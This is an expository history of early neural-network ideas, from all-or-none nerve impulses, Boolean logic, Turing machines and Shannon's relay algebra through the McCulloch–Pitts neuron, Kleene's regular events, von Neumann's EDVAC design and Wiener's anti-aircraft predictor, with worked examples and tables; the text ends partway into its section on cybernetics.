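# The Origins of Modern AI: Neural Logic, Cybernetics and the 1956 Dartmouth Workshop

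## Neurons, logic and computing machines before 1943

Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including chatbots and image generators, are artificial neural networks, which are large collections of simple arithmetical units trained on examples. Several of the ideas behind them are older than the electronic computer. Physiologists, logicians, engineers and a small school of mathematical biologists worked them out in the 1930s and early 1940s, before the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting from which the field took its name.

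A present-day network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a picture or a numerical code for each word of a sentence. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, and adds up the products. It then adds a constant, the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common function replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In symbols, output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). With inputs 1 and 3, weights 2 and −0.5 and a bias of −0.2, such a unit outputs 0.3. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer's outputs are the answer, for instance a probability for each word that could come next. Large networks have billions of weights, which are learned in training rather than set by hand. The weights start out random, and during training a program compares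 the network's answer with the right one, uses backpropagation to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

In symbolic AI, which dominated the field's early decades, a programmer writes facts and rules as explicit expressions, such as "copper is a metal" and "metals conduct electricity", and the program derives "copper conducts electricity" by matching expressions. Abraham (2002) notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that a symbolic program requires a precise logical description of the desired behaviour, whereas a network holds that description only implicitly, in its pattern of connections. Both approaches descend partly from McCulloch and Pitts's (1943) paper on a logical calculus of nerve activity. Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a largely self-taught mathematician half his age, could draw on physiology,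 logic and an existing mathematics of nerve networks.

### The all-or-none impulse

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses along a thread called the nerve fibre. Around 1900 nobody knew whether a stronger stimulus made a stronger pulse. The Cambridge physiologist Edgar Adrian described how the answer was found in his Nobel lecture, *The Activity of the Nerve Fibres* (1932). Francis Gotch had noticed that the electrical wave in a nerve lasted equally long whether the stimulus was strong or weak. He suggested that each fibre always gives its full response, and that a stronger stimulus only activates more fibres. Keith Lucas found the same behaviour in a strip of muscle with only a few fibres. As he raised the stimulus, the contraction grew in sudden steps, and there were never more steps than fibres.

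According to the all-or-none law, a neuron fires a full impulse when its input reaches a threshold and otherwise does not fire. Direct evidence from single nerve fibres became available only with the valve amplifier. Adrian and Yngve Zotterman cut down a frog's muscle until it held a single sense organ, then stretched it and recorded from the one fibre leading away. As the stretch increased, the impulses stayed the same size, but their rate rose from about 10 a second to 50 or more.

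The all-or-none law left theorists two ways to define the signal. They could use the single impulse, which either occurs or does not, or Adrian's frequency, which varies continuously. The mathematical biologists of the 1930s used the frequency. McCulloch and Pitts later used the single impulse, and much of what was new in their theory follows from that choice.

Charles Sherrington, who shared Adrian's prize, studied how neurons combine incoming impulses. Some impulses excite a neuron, and others inhibit it, making it less likely to fire. In *Inhibition as a Coordinative Factor*, Sherrington (1932) measured inhibition by how much it reduced a standard reflex twitch in a muscle. Two inhibitory volleys reduced the twitch more than one did, and an excitatory volley delivered after an inhibitory one cancelled part of its effect. He also found that two excitatory effects, each too weak to fire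 a neuron, could together reach the threshold. He concluded that excitation and inhibition add at the individual neuron like positive and negative numbers. The weighted sum in a unit of a present-day neural network has the same form, though Sherrington inferred his from the behaviour of whole groups of motor neurons and had no measurements of the strength of single connections.

### Propositions, tapes and relays

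A proposition is a statement that is either true or false. The algebra that George Boole founded in the nineteenth century builds compound propositions from simple ones. "A AND B" is true only when both are true, "A OR B" when at least one is, and "NOT A" when A is false. A truth table lists the result for every combination of inputs.

These three operations can express any truth table with a finite number of inputs. For example, the table for "exactly one of A and B is true" has two true rows, A without B and B without A, so the expression is (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). In general, ANDs and NOTs describe each true row, and ORs join the descriptions. The resulting expression can be very long because, as Dehghani (2026) points out in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, the number of rows to describe can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

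Alan Turing, a young Cambridge mathematician, asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide, for every formula of logic, whether it is provable. To answer, he had to define a mechanical procedure exactly. The machine in Turing (1936), *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its current state and the scanned symbol determine its next step, in which it can print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state.

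The machine in Turing's first example has four states, one for each step. It prints 0 and moves right, moves right again, prints 1 and moves right, then moves right once more and returns to the first state. Started on a blank tape, it prints 0, 1, 0, 1 on alternate squares forever. Turing showed how to write the rules of any such machine as a string of symbols. He used this to design a universal machine, which reads another machine's rules from its tape and computes whatever that machine would compute. He then used these results to prove that the decision procedure he had asked about cannot exist.

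Turing compared his machine to a person calculating a number, and justified the finite number of states by the limits of human memory. He offered no theory of the brain. According to Piccinini's *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* (2004), McCulloch and Pitts were the first to use the mathematical notion of computation in such a theory.

Claude Shannon, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, connected logic to hardware. Telephone exchanges of the time ran on relays, switches that an electric current opens and closes, and engineers designed relay circuits largely by trial and error. Shannon (1938), in *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, gave every circuit a "hindrance" of 0 if it is closed, so that current can pass, and 1 if it is open. He wrote + for two circuits joined in series, one after the other, and multiplication for two in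 parallel. Two switches X and Y in series then behave like this:

| Switch X | Switch Y | Hindrance X + Y | Does current flow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed (0) | closed (0) | 0 | yes |
| closed (0) | open (1) | 1 | no |
| open (1) | closed (0) | 1 | no |
| open (1) | open (1) | 1 | no |

Current flows through the series circuit only when X and Y are both closed, so it is an AND circuit in today's terms, where 1 usually stands for "on". Shannon used 1 for an open circuit, so in his scheme the series circuit expresses OR, because it is open if X or Y is open. Either convention works, since, as he remarked, swapping the meanings of addition and multiplication would give the same theorems. The last row, 1 + 1 = 1, is the only basic rule that differs from ordinary arithmetic.

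Shannon's method let an engineer write a circuit as an equation, shorten the equation, and build the shorter version. One of his examples reduces a circuit from thirteen contacts to six without changing what it does. His thesis, signed in August 1937 but dated 1940 on its title page, includes designs for an electric combination lock and a circuit that adds binary numbers. He also observed that the analogy works in reverse, so that circuits can represent logical relations. He wrote that he had some interesting results on this, but that they were "of no importance here". McCulloch and Pitts took this reverse approach, using neurons in place of relays.

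### Rashevsky's equations for nerve networks

By 1943, the year often given as the start of neural-network research, a group at the University of Chicago had been publishing mathematical models of nerve networks for years. Its founder, Nicolas Rashevsky, was a physicist from Ukraine who had studied dividing droplets at the Westinghouse laboratories in Pittsburgh, noticed that they resembled dividing cells, and taught himself biology. He wanted a mathematical biology that would relate to experiment as mathematical physics does. Physicists get results from ideal fluids and point masses, which do not exist, and Rashevsky thought biologists could start from equally fictitious cells. Experimenters were less sure of this approach. Abraham repeats a story that the chairman of physiology at Chicago asked Rashevsky where his apparatus was, and Rashevsky replied that he was a mathematical biologist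 and had none.

Rashevsky's theory of nerve excitation supposed that a stimulus produces two factors in the fibre, an exciting one, e, and an inhibiting one, i. In the usual notation, with S for the strength of the stimulus:

de/dt = AS − a(e − e₀)

di/dt = BS − b(i − i₀)

Each factor grows in proportion to the stimulus and decays towards its resting level, e₀ or i₀, and the fibre fires when e exceeds i. In Rashevsky's network models, the same two kinds of influence come from other fibres and determine how often a fibre fires. He and his students used such models to propose mechanisms for conditioned reflexes, distinguishing larger stimuli from smaller ones, and perceiving visual patterns. From 1939 they had their own journal, the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, which also published the 1943 calculus.

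One of the students, Alston Householder, studied networks whose fibres form closed loops, and asked what steady level of activity they settle into under constant stimulation. Pitts, who attended classes at Chicago without ever enrolling, generalised the answer. Pitts (1942), in *The Linear Theory of Neuron Networks*, assumed that a fibre stays inactive until its stimulation reaches a threshold, then responds in proportion to the excess, and above some upper limit gives a constant response. A steady state of the whole network then satisfies the matrix equation

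(I − M)y = R

where y lists the activity at each junction, M holds the effects of the junctions on one another, R collects the fixed contributions, including outside stimulation, and I is the identity matrix. With a single junction that feeds half its activity back to itself and receives an outside stimulus of 2, this reduces to y = 2 + 0.5y, so y = 4. Larger networks are harder because every chain of fibres may be below its threshold, in its proportional range or at its ceiling, and M differs from case to case. A network with Q chains has 3^Q such cases. Pitts's method was to solve the equation for each and keep the solutions that agree with the case assumed, and he expected that inspection would dispose of most of them.

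In the second part of the same work, Pitts (1943) studied how activity in a network changes over time. In the one-junction example, a small disturbance halves at every step and dies away; if the junction fed back one and a half times its activity, the disturbance would grow. Pitts worked out the conditions under which disturbances die away or grow in networks of any shape. He also posed the "inverse network problem" of constructing a network that produces a given pattern of activity, and showed how to solve it for a defined family of patterns using sets of loops that share one junction. Training a modern network is also a search for connections that produce a wanted behaviour, but Pitts calculated the connections from the pattern instead of having the network learn them.

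The 1943 calculus made the activity of neurons discrete, whereas Rashevsky's and Pitts's equations had let it take any value within a range. Piccinini describes the change as one from the continuous mathematics of physicists to the discrete mathematics of logicians, but Pitts had already made time advance in equal steps. He did this by replacing each slow fibre with a chain of imaginary fast ones, and the 1943 calculus relies on much the same device. The Chicago group did not yet use logic to describe neurons, and Piccinini found no logical or computational language about them in anything the group wrote before McCulloch arrived. Jerome Lettvin, Pitts's closest friend, later recalled that Pitts thought of the brain as a logical machine before meeting McCulloch, but Piccinini found no independent evidence for this.

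### Three kinds of historical link

Lettvin's recollection is a good reason for caution about this history, because many claims that one idea came from another rest on memory or on resemblance alone. It helps to distinguish three relations.

An influence is documented if citation, correspondence, collaboration or the later author's own statement can establish it. Householder's influence on Pitts is clearly documented, because Pitts told his readers to study four of Householder's papers first and thanked Householder for advice. Turing's influence on McCulloch is also documented, because McCulloch said at a 1948 symposium that reading Turing's paper had led him in the "right direction".

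In 1936 the American logician Alonzo Church defined calculability in terms quite unlike Turing's. Turing had reached his own definition without knowing of Church's, and when he learned of it he added a proof that the two were equivalent.

Two works can look alike in hindsight without any evidence that one led to the other. McCulloch and Householder both puzzled over closed loops of nerve activity, but Piccinini found no sign that McCulloch studied Householder's work. Pitts's 1942 model of a nerve fibre, silent up to a threshold and proportional above it, looks more like many units in today's networks than the on-off neuron of 1943 does, but there is currently no evidence that it led to them.

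### Main works, 1936–1986

- 1936: Turing, *On Computable Numbers*
- 1938: Shannon, *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*; Rashevsky, *Mathematical Biophysics*
- 1941: Householder's first paper on nerve-fibre networks
- 1942–43: Pitts, *The Linear Theory of Neuron Networks*
- 1943: McCulloch and Pitts, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*; Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*
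- 1948: Wiener, *Cybernetics*; Shannon, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*; Turing, *Intelligent Machinery*
- 1949: Hebb, *The Organization of Behavior*
- 1950: Turing, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*
- 1956: the Dartmouth workshop; Newell and Simon, *The Logic Theory Machine*
- 1958: Rosenblatt, *The Perceptron*
- 1959: Samuel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*
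- 1969: Minsky and Papert, *Perceptrons*
- 1986: Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*

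## The McCulloch–Pitts neuron

McCulloch had been looking for a logic of the nervous system for more than a decade when he met Pitts. As Abraham recounts, he told a teacher in 1917 that he wanted to find out what numbers are, such that people can know them, and what people are, such that they can know numbers. He thought mathematicians had answered the first half. For the second he studied philosophy, psychology and finally medicine, and in the 1920s he imagined a smallest possible mental event, the "psychon", as psychology's equivalent of the atom in chemistry. A psychon either happens or does not, and it happens only if its cause has happened. Its occurrence therefore "proposes" that cause to later psychons, and several psychons together can express a more complicated proposition. Around 1929 it struck McCulloch that the all-or-none impulses of neurons had these properties. All of this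 comes from his own recollections decades later, and Piccinini knows of no papers from the time that confirm it.

McCulloch had trouble describing closed loops of neurons. He described the activity of a net by assigning a time to each impulse and relating it to the earlier impulses that caused it. But in a loop, an impulse can travel round and re-excite the neuron it started from, so an event seemed to cause itself. Pitts, who had studied logic with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, divided time into equal steps in his neuron networks. This offered a solution, because an impulse at step 5 and the impulse it causes in the same neuron at step 8 are separate events. They began working together around the end of 1941, and Pitts lived with McCulloch's family for about a year. According to McCulloch, Pitts did the difficult mathematics, including the treatment of loops, using techniques that McCulloch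 did not understand.

### Five assumptions and a rule

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, built their theory on five assumptions:

1. A neuron either fires or does not.
2. A neuron fires only when impulses reach a fixed number of its synapses, the junctions through which other neurons act on it, at almost the same moment. This number does not depend on the neuron's past activity or on where the synapses sit.
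3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
4. A single active inhibitory synapse stops the neuron from firing at that moment, however much excitation arrives.
5. The connections never change.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons fit this description only loosely. A neuron that has just fired is harder to excite for a while, then sometimes easier than usual, which conflicts with the second assumption. Experiments had not yet settled whether inhibition is an absolute veto or only raises the threshold. Learning also changes something in the net, whatever its mechanism. The third assumption matters most to the mathematics because it puts every neuron on a common clock whose tick is one synaptic delay, a little over half a millisecond in a real nerve cell. The state of the net at one tick then determines its state at the next.

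In modern notation, write xᵢ(t) = 1 if neuron i fires at time t and 0 if it does not. Let E be the number of excitatory synapses on it that are active at time t, I the number of active inhibitory synapses, and θᵢ its threshold. Then

xᵢ(t + 1) = 1 if E ≥ θᵢ and I = 0; otherwise xᵢ(t + 1) = 0.

One neuron may have several synapses on another, and each counts separately, so the number of synapses acts as a whole-number weight. Dehghani points out that inhibition works differently from a negative weight in a present-day network. Under the 1943 rule, a neuron with a threshold of 2, three active excitatory synapses and one active inhibitory synapse does not fire. If inhibition only subtracted 1 from the total, the neuron would reach 3 − 1 = 2 and fire. A weighted unit reproduces this veto only when its negative weights are large enough to outweigh all the excitation it could receive.

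### Logic gates made of neurons

No physiologist had found a case in which a single synapse fired a neuron, and the neurons in the paper's diagrams accordingly have a threshold of two. Four small nets are enough to build all the others. Each consists of one neuron with inputs from A, or from A and B:

| Net | Excitatory synapses | Inhibitory synapses | The neuron fires at t + 1 if, at time t, |
|---|---|---|---|
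| Delay | two from A | none | A fired |
| OR | two from A, two from B | none | A or B fired, or both |
| AND | one from A, one from B | none | A and B both fired |
| AND NOT | two from A | one from B | A fired and B did not |

A neuron cannot compute NOT A from A alone, because it would have to fire when A is silent, and it cannot fire without excitation. It needs a second input that fires at every step, which A can then veto. For the same reason, a net without such a source can never respond to complete silence. McCulloch and Pitts showed that nets without loops can express exactly those combinations of statements about the past, up to a fixed number of steps back, that are false when all their component statements are false.

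"Exactly one of A and B" satisfies the condition, and takes two AND NOT neurons feeding an OR neuron. Each layer of neurons takes one step, so the answer arrives two steps after the inputs. No single threshold unit can compute this function, which later became a standard objection to the simplest perceptrons. Unlike a formula on paper, a network also depends on timing. If one input reaches an AND neuron through three neurons and the other through one, the AND neuron combines signals from different moments, and the designer has to add two delay neurons to the shorter path.

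McCulloch and Pitts set out to solve two problems. The first was to calculate what a given net does, and the second was to find a net that does a given thing. The second is the inverse problem that Pitts had posed for his continuous equations, with a logical formula in place of a level of activity. Both problems have short solutions for nets without loops. To describe a net, one writes down the condition on each neuron's inputs one step earlier, then replaces each input with its own condition until only the receptors remain. This process must end because the net has no loops. To build a net, one starts with the innermost brackets of the formula, chooses the small net that matches, and works outwards. The resulting net is never the only solution, since a designer can always add neurons without changing what the net does.

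### The heat illusion

The paper's worked example is an oddity of the sense of touch. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment and is then gone can feel hot, whereas one held against the skin feels cold, with no warmth beforehand. McCulloch and Pitts assumed one receptor for heat, one for cold, and one neuron for each sensation. They set the length of a brief touch at one step and that of a longer one at two, and wrote the requirements as follows:

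heat sensation at t = heat receptor at t − 1 OR (cold receptor at t − 3 AND NOT cold receptor at t − 2)

cold sensation at t = cold receptor at t − 2 AND cold receptor at t − 1

Two intermediate neurons complete the net. Neuron *a* repeats the signal of the cold receptor one step late. Neuron *b* fires if *a* was active one step earlier and the cold receptor was not, so it signals that the cold has just stopped. The cold-sensation neuron computes *a* AND cold receptor, and the heat-sensation neuron computes heat receptor OR *b*. Applying the rule step by step gives these firings:

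| Time step | Brief touch: neurons that fire | Longer touch: neurons that fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cold receptor | cold receptor |
| 2 | *a* | cold receptor, *a* |
| 3 | *b* | *a*, **cold sensation** |
| 4 | **heat sensation** | *b* |
| 5 | none | **heat sensation** |

The brief touch correctly produces heat and no cold. The longer touch correctly produces cold first, but the last row shows a flash of heat two steps later. The formula gives this heat after a touch of any length, because the cold always stops eventually. This conflicts with the paper's description of the longer touch as feeling only cold. Adding AND NOT cold receptor at t − 4 to the bracket fixes the problem by restricting the heat signal to touches of exactly one step, and the same construction then yields a slightly larger net.

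McCulloch and Pitts used this circuit to illustrate that what a person perceives depends on the wiring between the receptors and the sensation as well as on the outside world. They did not claim that the skin and brain contain this circuit, and they said that other assumptions about the receptors would lead to other nets that produce the same illusion.

McCulloch and Pitts defended their less realistic assumptions by showing that nets built on different assumptions have equivalents among their own. For example, if inhibition only raises the threshold by one, a neuron with threshold 1, excitatory inputs B and C and an inhibitory input A fires when A is silent and B or C is active, or when all three are active. Neurons with absolute inhibition can compute the same logical expression, though they take two steps instead of one. Chains of delay neurons can likewise replace a neuron that adds up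 impulses arriving at different times. Equivalent nets compute the same thing, but may differ in how long they take and how many neurons they need.

### Loops and memory

The response of a net without loops depends only on inputs within a fixed number of steps, equal to the length of its longest path. By contrast, a neuron with a threshold of two and two synapses back onto itself can keep firing indefinitely. Once an outside impulse makes it fire, it fires at every later step until an inhibitory impulse stops it. Its activity then shows that the impulse came, but not when. McCulloch and Pitts also described a loop that stays active only as long as some condition has held at every step, and a ring of n neurons around which one impulse travels, so that each neuron fires at every nth step. Such nets are now called recurrent networks, and they store information in their activity while their connections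 stay fixed.

This memory has a strict limit. Each neuron is either on or off, so a net of N neurons has at most 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^N different states. Three neurons have 8 states, and ten have 1,024. If the outside input stays constant, the present state fixes the next one, so as soon as a state recurs, everything that followed it the first time follows again. Dehghani illustrates this with three neurons. At each step the first copies the second, the second copies the third, and the third fires if the first was active and the second was not. Started with the first and third active, the net passes through

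101 → 011 → 110 → 100 → 001 → 010 → 100 → …

and repeats the last three states forever. Once it is in that cycle, nothing in its activity reveals which of several possible starting states it came from.

A net with loops is harder to describe with formulas, because the method of substituting conditions never ends. McCulloch and Pitts had to add phrases such as "there was a time at which" and "at all times up to now", which ordinary propositional logic does not have. They chose the smallest set of neurons whose removal would break every loop, listed all the on-off combinations of those neurons, and wrote formulas for how one combination follows another.

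Few readers have managed to follow the paper's details. Its notation mixes Carnap's logical symbols with those of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and McCulloch himself later thought this had made the paper needlessly inaccessible (Kay 2001, *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*). McCulloch and Pitts conceded that for lack of space they had presented this argument "very sketchily". Piccinini calls the treatment of loops "almost impenetrable" and reports that it contains errors. He also cites a 1944 review by Frederic Fitch, a Yale logician who had known McCulloch there. Fitch objected that, strictly speaking, the paper offered no logical calculus, since it had rules for forming expressions but none for deducing one from another.

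### Nets and Turing machines

Many later writers credit the paper with proving that its nets can compute anything a Turing machine can. Piccinini quotes an example from a 2000 neuroscience article and objects that McCulloch and Pitts proved nothing about what their nets can compute, and that they asserted something different.

In a single paragraph at the end of the technical part of their paper, McCulloch and Pitts wrote that a net equipped with a tape, scanners to read it and the means to move and mark it can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. Without a tape, nets with loops can compute some of these numbers, "but no others, and not all of them". They called all this "easily shown" and gave no proof. Nets without a tape are limited because N neurons have only 2^N states, whereas a Turing machine's tape is unlimited. A net can replace the machine's internal states, but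 the tape must be supplied separately.

McCulloch did much to spread the stronger version. In a 1948 letter he wrote that the paper showed that such nets "can compute any computable number", and in a public discussion the same year he said that he and Pitts had been "treating the brain as a Turing machine". Kay likewise says the passage points to an equivalence between nets and Turing machines, and she ends her quotation just before the clause that denies this for nets without a tape. Some weaker claims are true. For any computation of limited length there is a net large enough to perform it, and a series of ever larger nets can handle inputs of every size, though no single net can.

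In the same paragraph, McCulloch and Pitts mention the Turing machine and Turing's definition of computability, which contradicts Lettvin's later claim that neither man knew Turing's 1936 paper when they wrote theirs. They thought they had given that definition a "psychological justification", on the grounds that a Turing machine can compute whatever an organism can. This argument holds only if brains can do no more than the nets can, which they assumed.

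In the summer of 1951, the mathematician Stephen Kleene worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, on the question of which histories of input a net can detect by firing a particular neuron. He had found the 1943 account of loops obscure and come across an apparent counterexample to it, so he started afresh. His answer, in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (Kleene, 1951), was a class of histories that he called "regular events". He thought the name was not very descriptive and invited suggestions for a better one. He published a revised version of the paper in 1956.

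A regular event is any pattern built from single inputs with three operations: choosing between two patterns, placing one after the other, and repeating a pattern any number of times. For example, "an even number of impulses so far" is regular. With 1 for a step with an impulse and 0 for a step without, every such history is a series of pieces of two kinds: a single 0, or a 1 followed by any number of 0s and another 1. To track this event, a net needs to store only whether the number of impulses so far is even or odd.

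The pattern "some number of 1s, followed by the same number of 0s" is not regular. A net of N neurons has at most 2^N states, but there are 2^N + 1 histories in the series no 1s, one 1, two 1s and so on up to 2^N. At least two of these histories must therefore leave the net in the same state. The net will then respond identically to whatever comes next, although each history requires a different number of 0s.

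Kleene also asked what any machine with a finite number of internal states can detect. Such machines, called finite automata, have exactly the power of McCulloch–Pitts nets. Kleene's theorem, in today's terms, is that the regular languages are precisely the sets of symbol sequences that finite automata can recognise. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, a founding work of automata theory, Rabin and Scott name the nerve nets of McCulloch and Pitts as one of the first definitions of a finite automaton, and Kleene as a particular influence on their own work. They thought finiteness brought the theory closer to physical machines, and doubted that practical problems often need the extra power of a Turing machine. The "regular expressions" that programmers use to search text descend from Kleene's notation.

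### Neurons as computer parts

The paper had its most immediate effect on engineers. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw its relevance to computing machines and, according to Kay, told his friend John von Neumann about it. Von Neumann was then advising the University of Pennsylvania team planning EDVAC, an electronic computer that would store its instructions in the same memory as its data. In the summer of 1945, *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (von Neumann, 1945) described the logical design of such a machine using idealised neurons in place of electronic parts.

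Von Neumann cited the 1943 paper and followed it in leaving out fatigue, variable thresholds and learning. His "E-elements" have thresholds of 1, 2 or 3, absolute inhibition and a fixed delay. He estimated that each would take one or two vacuum tubes to build, but he wanted to settle the logic first and the radio engineering later. Assumptions that are doubtful for nerve cells were harmless in a machine. He observed that the nervous system presumably has no common clock, but a machine can have one and use it to regenerate every pulse at exactly the right moment. Each element's delay would be about a microsecond, a thousandth of a human neuron's.

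His circuit for adding binary numbers shows how compact the notation is. It takes in the two numbers one digit at a time, starting with the smallest place. Three elements, with thresholds of 1, 2 and 3, all receive the same three inputs: the current digit of each number and the carry from the previous step. The element with threshold 2 produces the next carry, because a carry arises whenever at least two of the three inputs are 1. A fourth element gives the digit of the sum. It fires if the threshold-1 element fires without the threshold-2 element, or if the threshold-3 element fires, so it fires when the number of 1s is odd. Adding 3 (binary 11) and 1 (binary 01) goes like this:

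| Place | Digits | Carry in | Number of 1s | Sum digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ones | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| twos | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| fours | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum digits, read from the bottom up, are 100, which is 4.

For memory, von Neumann used the smallest possible loop, an element that excites itself and so holds one binary digit until a signal on another line clears it. Kay writes that the closed loops of McCulloch and Pitts became the model for the EDVAC's memory. This is true of the one-digit store only in a limited sense because, as von Neumann noted, it corresponds to the "trigger circuits" that engineers were already making from one or two tubes. To store many digits, he considered long chains and rings of elements, but found that they wasted tubes and instead used delay devices, which contain no E-elements. He documents an influence on how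 he described circuits, but the circuits themselves had other sources. Introducing a reprint of von Neumann's report, the historian William Aspray explains that J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who led the Pennsylvania team, claimed the stored-program idea as fundamentally theirs. Aspray credits von Neumann alone with the theoretical description, free of engineering detail.

The notation spread with the report, the first widely circulated document on stored-program computers. Turing cited the report in his own computer design of 1945 and was using the notation by 1946, according to Piccinini, who cites Andrew Hodges's biography. Piccinini regards the 1943 method of assembling circuits from a few building blocks as a source of logic design, the part of computer engineering that deals with logic gates.

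Real parts fail, however, and the calculus has nothing to offer on failure. McCulloch had left malfunctions out deliberately, since he wanted a theory of knowledge and not a theory of error. Von Neumann had already worried in 1945 that a single fault could spoil an entire calculation, and in lectures of 1952, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, he treated error as part of the problem. One of his devices takes three copies of a signal and outputs whatever the majority say. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the device itself fails with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

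ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

With ε = 1% and p = 5% this comes to about 1.7%, so the output is more reliable than the inputs. Repeating the step cannot bring the error below 1%, because the last device still fails 1% of the time. Von Neumann therefore replaced each line with a bundle of lines carrying the same message, and took the state of the majority as the message. If the components fail rarely enough and the bundles are large enough, the designer can make the chance of a wrong result as small as desired, but this requires a very large number of parts.

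### Physiologists and philosophers

Neurophysiologists largely ignored the paper, though it was nominally about their subject. Lettvin, who complained about this long afterwards, had expected a theory, however strange, to stimulate a field that had none, but it inspired the people who went on to create artificial intelligence instead. Piccinini finds the neglect easy to understand, because the theory neither explained nor predicted any measurements and had little to do with what physiologists could do in a laboratory. Even McCulloch and Pitts made no direct use of it in their later experiments. The paper's reference list, which consisted of three books on logic, cannot have helped either.

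McCulloch and Pitts's own results also made the theory hard to test. Since indefinitely many nets produce any given behaviour, a net that reproduces the heat illusion is no evidence that the nervous system contains that net. They acknowledged in their conclusions that behaviour does not determine the net, although only one of the imaginable nets exists. Lettvin defended them by saying that McCulloch had never meant the calculus to describe any known circuit, and that a consistent set of idealised neurons seemed to him the greater achievement. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it gives physiologists little reason to use the calculus. Many mathematically minded neuroscientists later went back to differential equations like those Rashevsky had used.

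Mathematicians and engineers such as Wiener and von Neumann cared less about how closely the model matched real neurons than about the prospect of building machines with the method. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whom Piccinini cites, sees the paper as the common origin of symbolic AI and connectionism. The paper's content seems to support her view, since it treats reasoning as operations on propositions and also derives those operations from the connections between simple units.

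McCulloch and Pitts also used their model to draw conclusions about the mind. They identified the psychon, a proposed smallest unit of mental activity, with the activity of a single neuron. Because they considered that activity "inherently propositional", they concluded that every mental event is about something. They thought this removed the mystery from the relation between mind and brain. Some of their conclusions follow from the mathematics. For example, when an OR neuron fires, its output doesn't show which input caused it, so a brain made of such neurons could not in general reconstruct the past from its present activity. They also argued that psychiatrists never need a patient's history for a prognosis, because the present state of the net and its inputs determine what happens next. This is correct in principle, but psychiatrists don't know the state of every neuron and so may still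 need the history.

Piccinini objects to the step from logic to meaning. McCulloch and Pitts simplified neurons until the relations between impulses matched the relations between propositions. They then treated the impulses as having propositional content, meaning that an impulse represents something that can be true or false, and wrote as if the simplification justified this, which it does not. If a neuron fires exactly when A and B have fired, an observer can describe its firing with the sentence "A and B fired", but that doesn't establish that the firing means this, or anything else, to the animal. Shannon's relays follow the same logic, and a relay circuit's ability to compute AND is no reason to think that it has ideas.

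McCulloch's argument, which goes back to the psychon, was that an impulse implies its cause and so refers to it. But smoke also implies fire, and most people would hesitate to call smoke a thought about fire. Piccinini notes that McCulloch never formulated, let alone solved, the problem of how a brain state comes to have content, and that philosophers did not discuss it explicitly in connection with computational theories of the mind until the late 1960s. Dehghani, who is more sympathetic to the 1943 model, agrees on the main point and treats the propositions as descriptions that an analyst assigns to the net.

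### The missing learning rule

McCulloch and Pitts proved that loops can replace changeable synapses, so their fifth assumption, that connections never change, does not exclude learning. In their example, neuron 2 can always fire neuron 3, while neuron 1 has no effect on it at first. Once neurons 1 and 2 have fired at the same time, neuron 1 can fire neuron 3 by itself from then on, much as a dog that has heard a bell at feeding time may later salivate at the bell alone. A net with fixed connections can do the same. One neuron detects the first time that 1 and 2 fire together and starts a loop that stays active forever, and another neuron passes on signals from neuron 1 only while the loop is running.

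McCulloch and Pitts did not believe that animals learn like this, and wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They pointed out that learning survives sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma, so they took it to be a lasting physical change. They needed the theorem only to show that their logic could still describe a nervous system that had undergone such changes.

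A McCulloch–Pitts net can use loops to reproduce the effects of learning, but its designer must foresee each association and build a loop for it in advance. The 1943 paper gives no rule for which connections to change, or by how much, after a net gives a wrong answer. Pitts published a mathematical theory of learning and conditioning in the same year, but it described how responses change from one trial to the next and made no reference to neurons.

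## Feedback and cybernetics

In the early 1940s, control engineers already had machines that responded to their own errors, such as the powered steering gear of ships. An error changes such a machine's next movement but not its construction, so the machine does not learn from it. Norbert Wiener made this use of error central to a new science, cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

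### The anti-aircraft predictor

Cybernetics grew out of a gunnery problem that Wiener (1948) described in *Cybernetics*. By 1940 a military aircraft flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of an anti-aircraft shell. Gunners had to aim at the point where the plane would be when the shell arrived, and they needed a machine to calculate it. The simplest method was to extend the plane's course in a straight line, which worked well until the first shell burst and the pilot began to zigzag. Wiener thought that even a zigzagging pilot would be partly predictable, because too sharp a turn makes a pilot faint, the controls take time to change the plane's path, and people under fire tend to fall back on their training. He and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to design a machine that would predict a curved flight path from its earlier part.

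They soon found that reducing one kind of error increased another. A predictor that followed smooth curves accurately was so sensitive that small irregularities set it oscillating. A less sensitive one did better on rough curves but worse on smooth ones. The best design therefore depended on how irregular the flight paths usually were, so Wiener started from the statistics of those paths. He looked for the operation on past data that would minimise the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual values.

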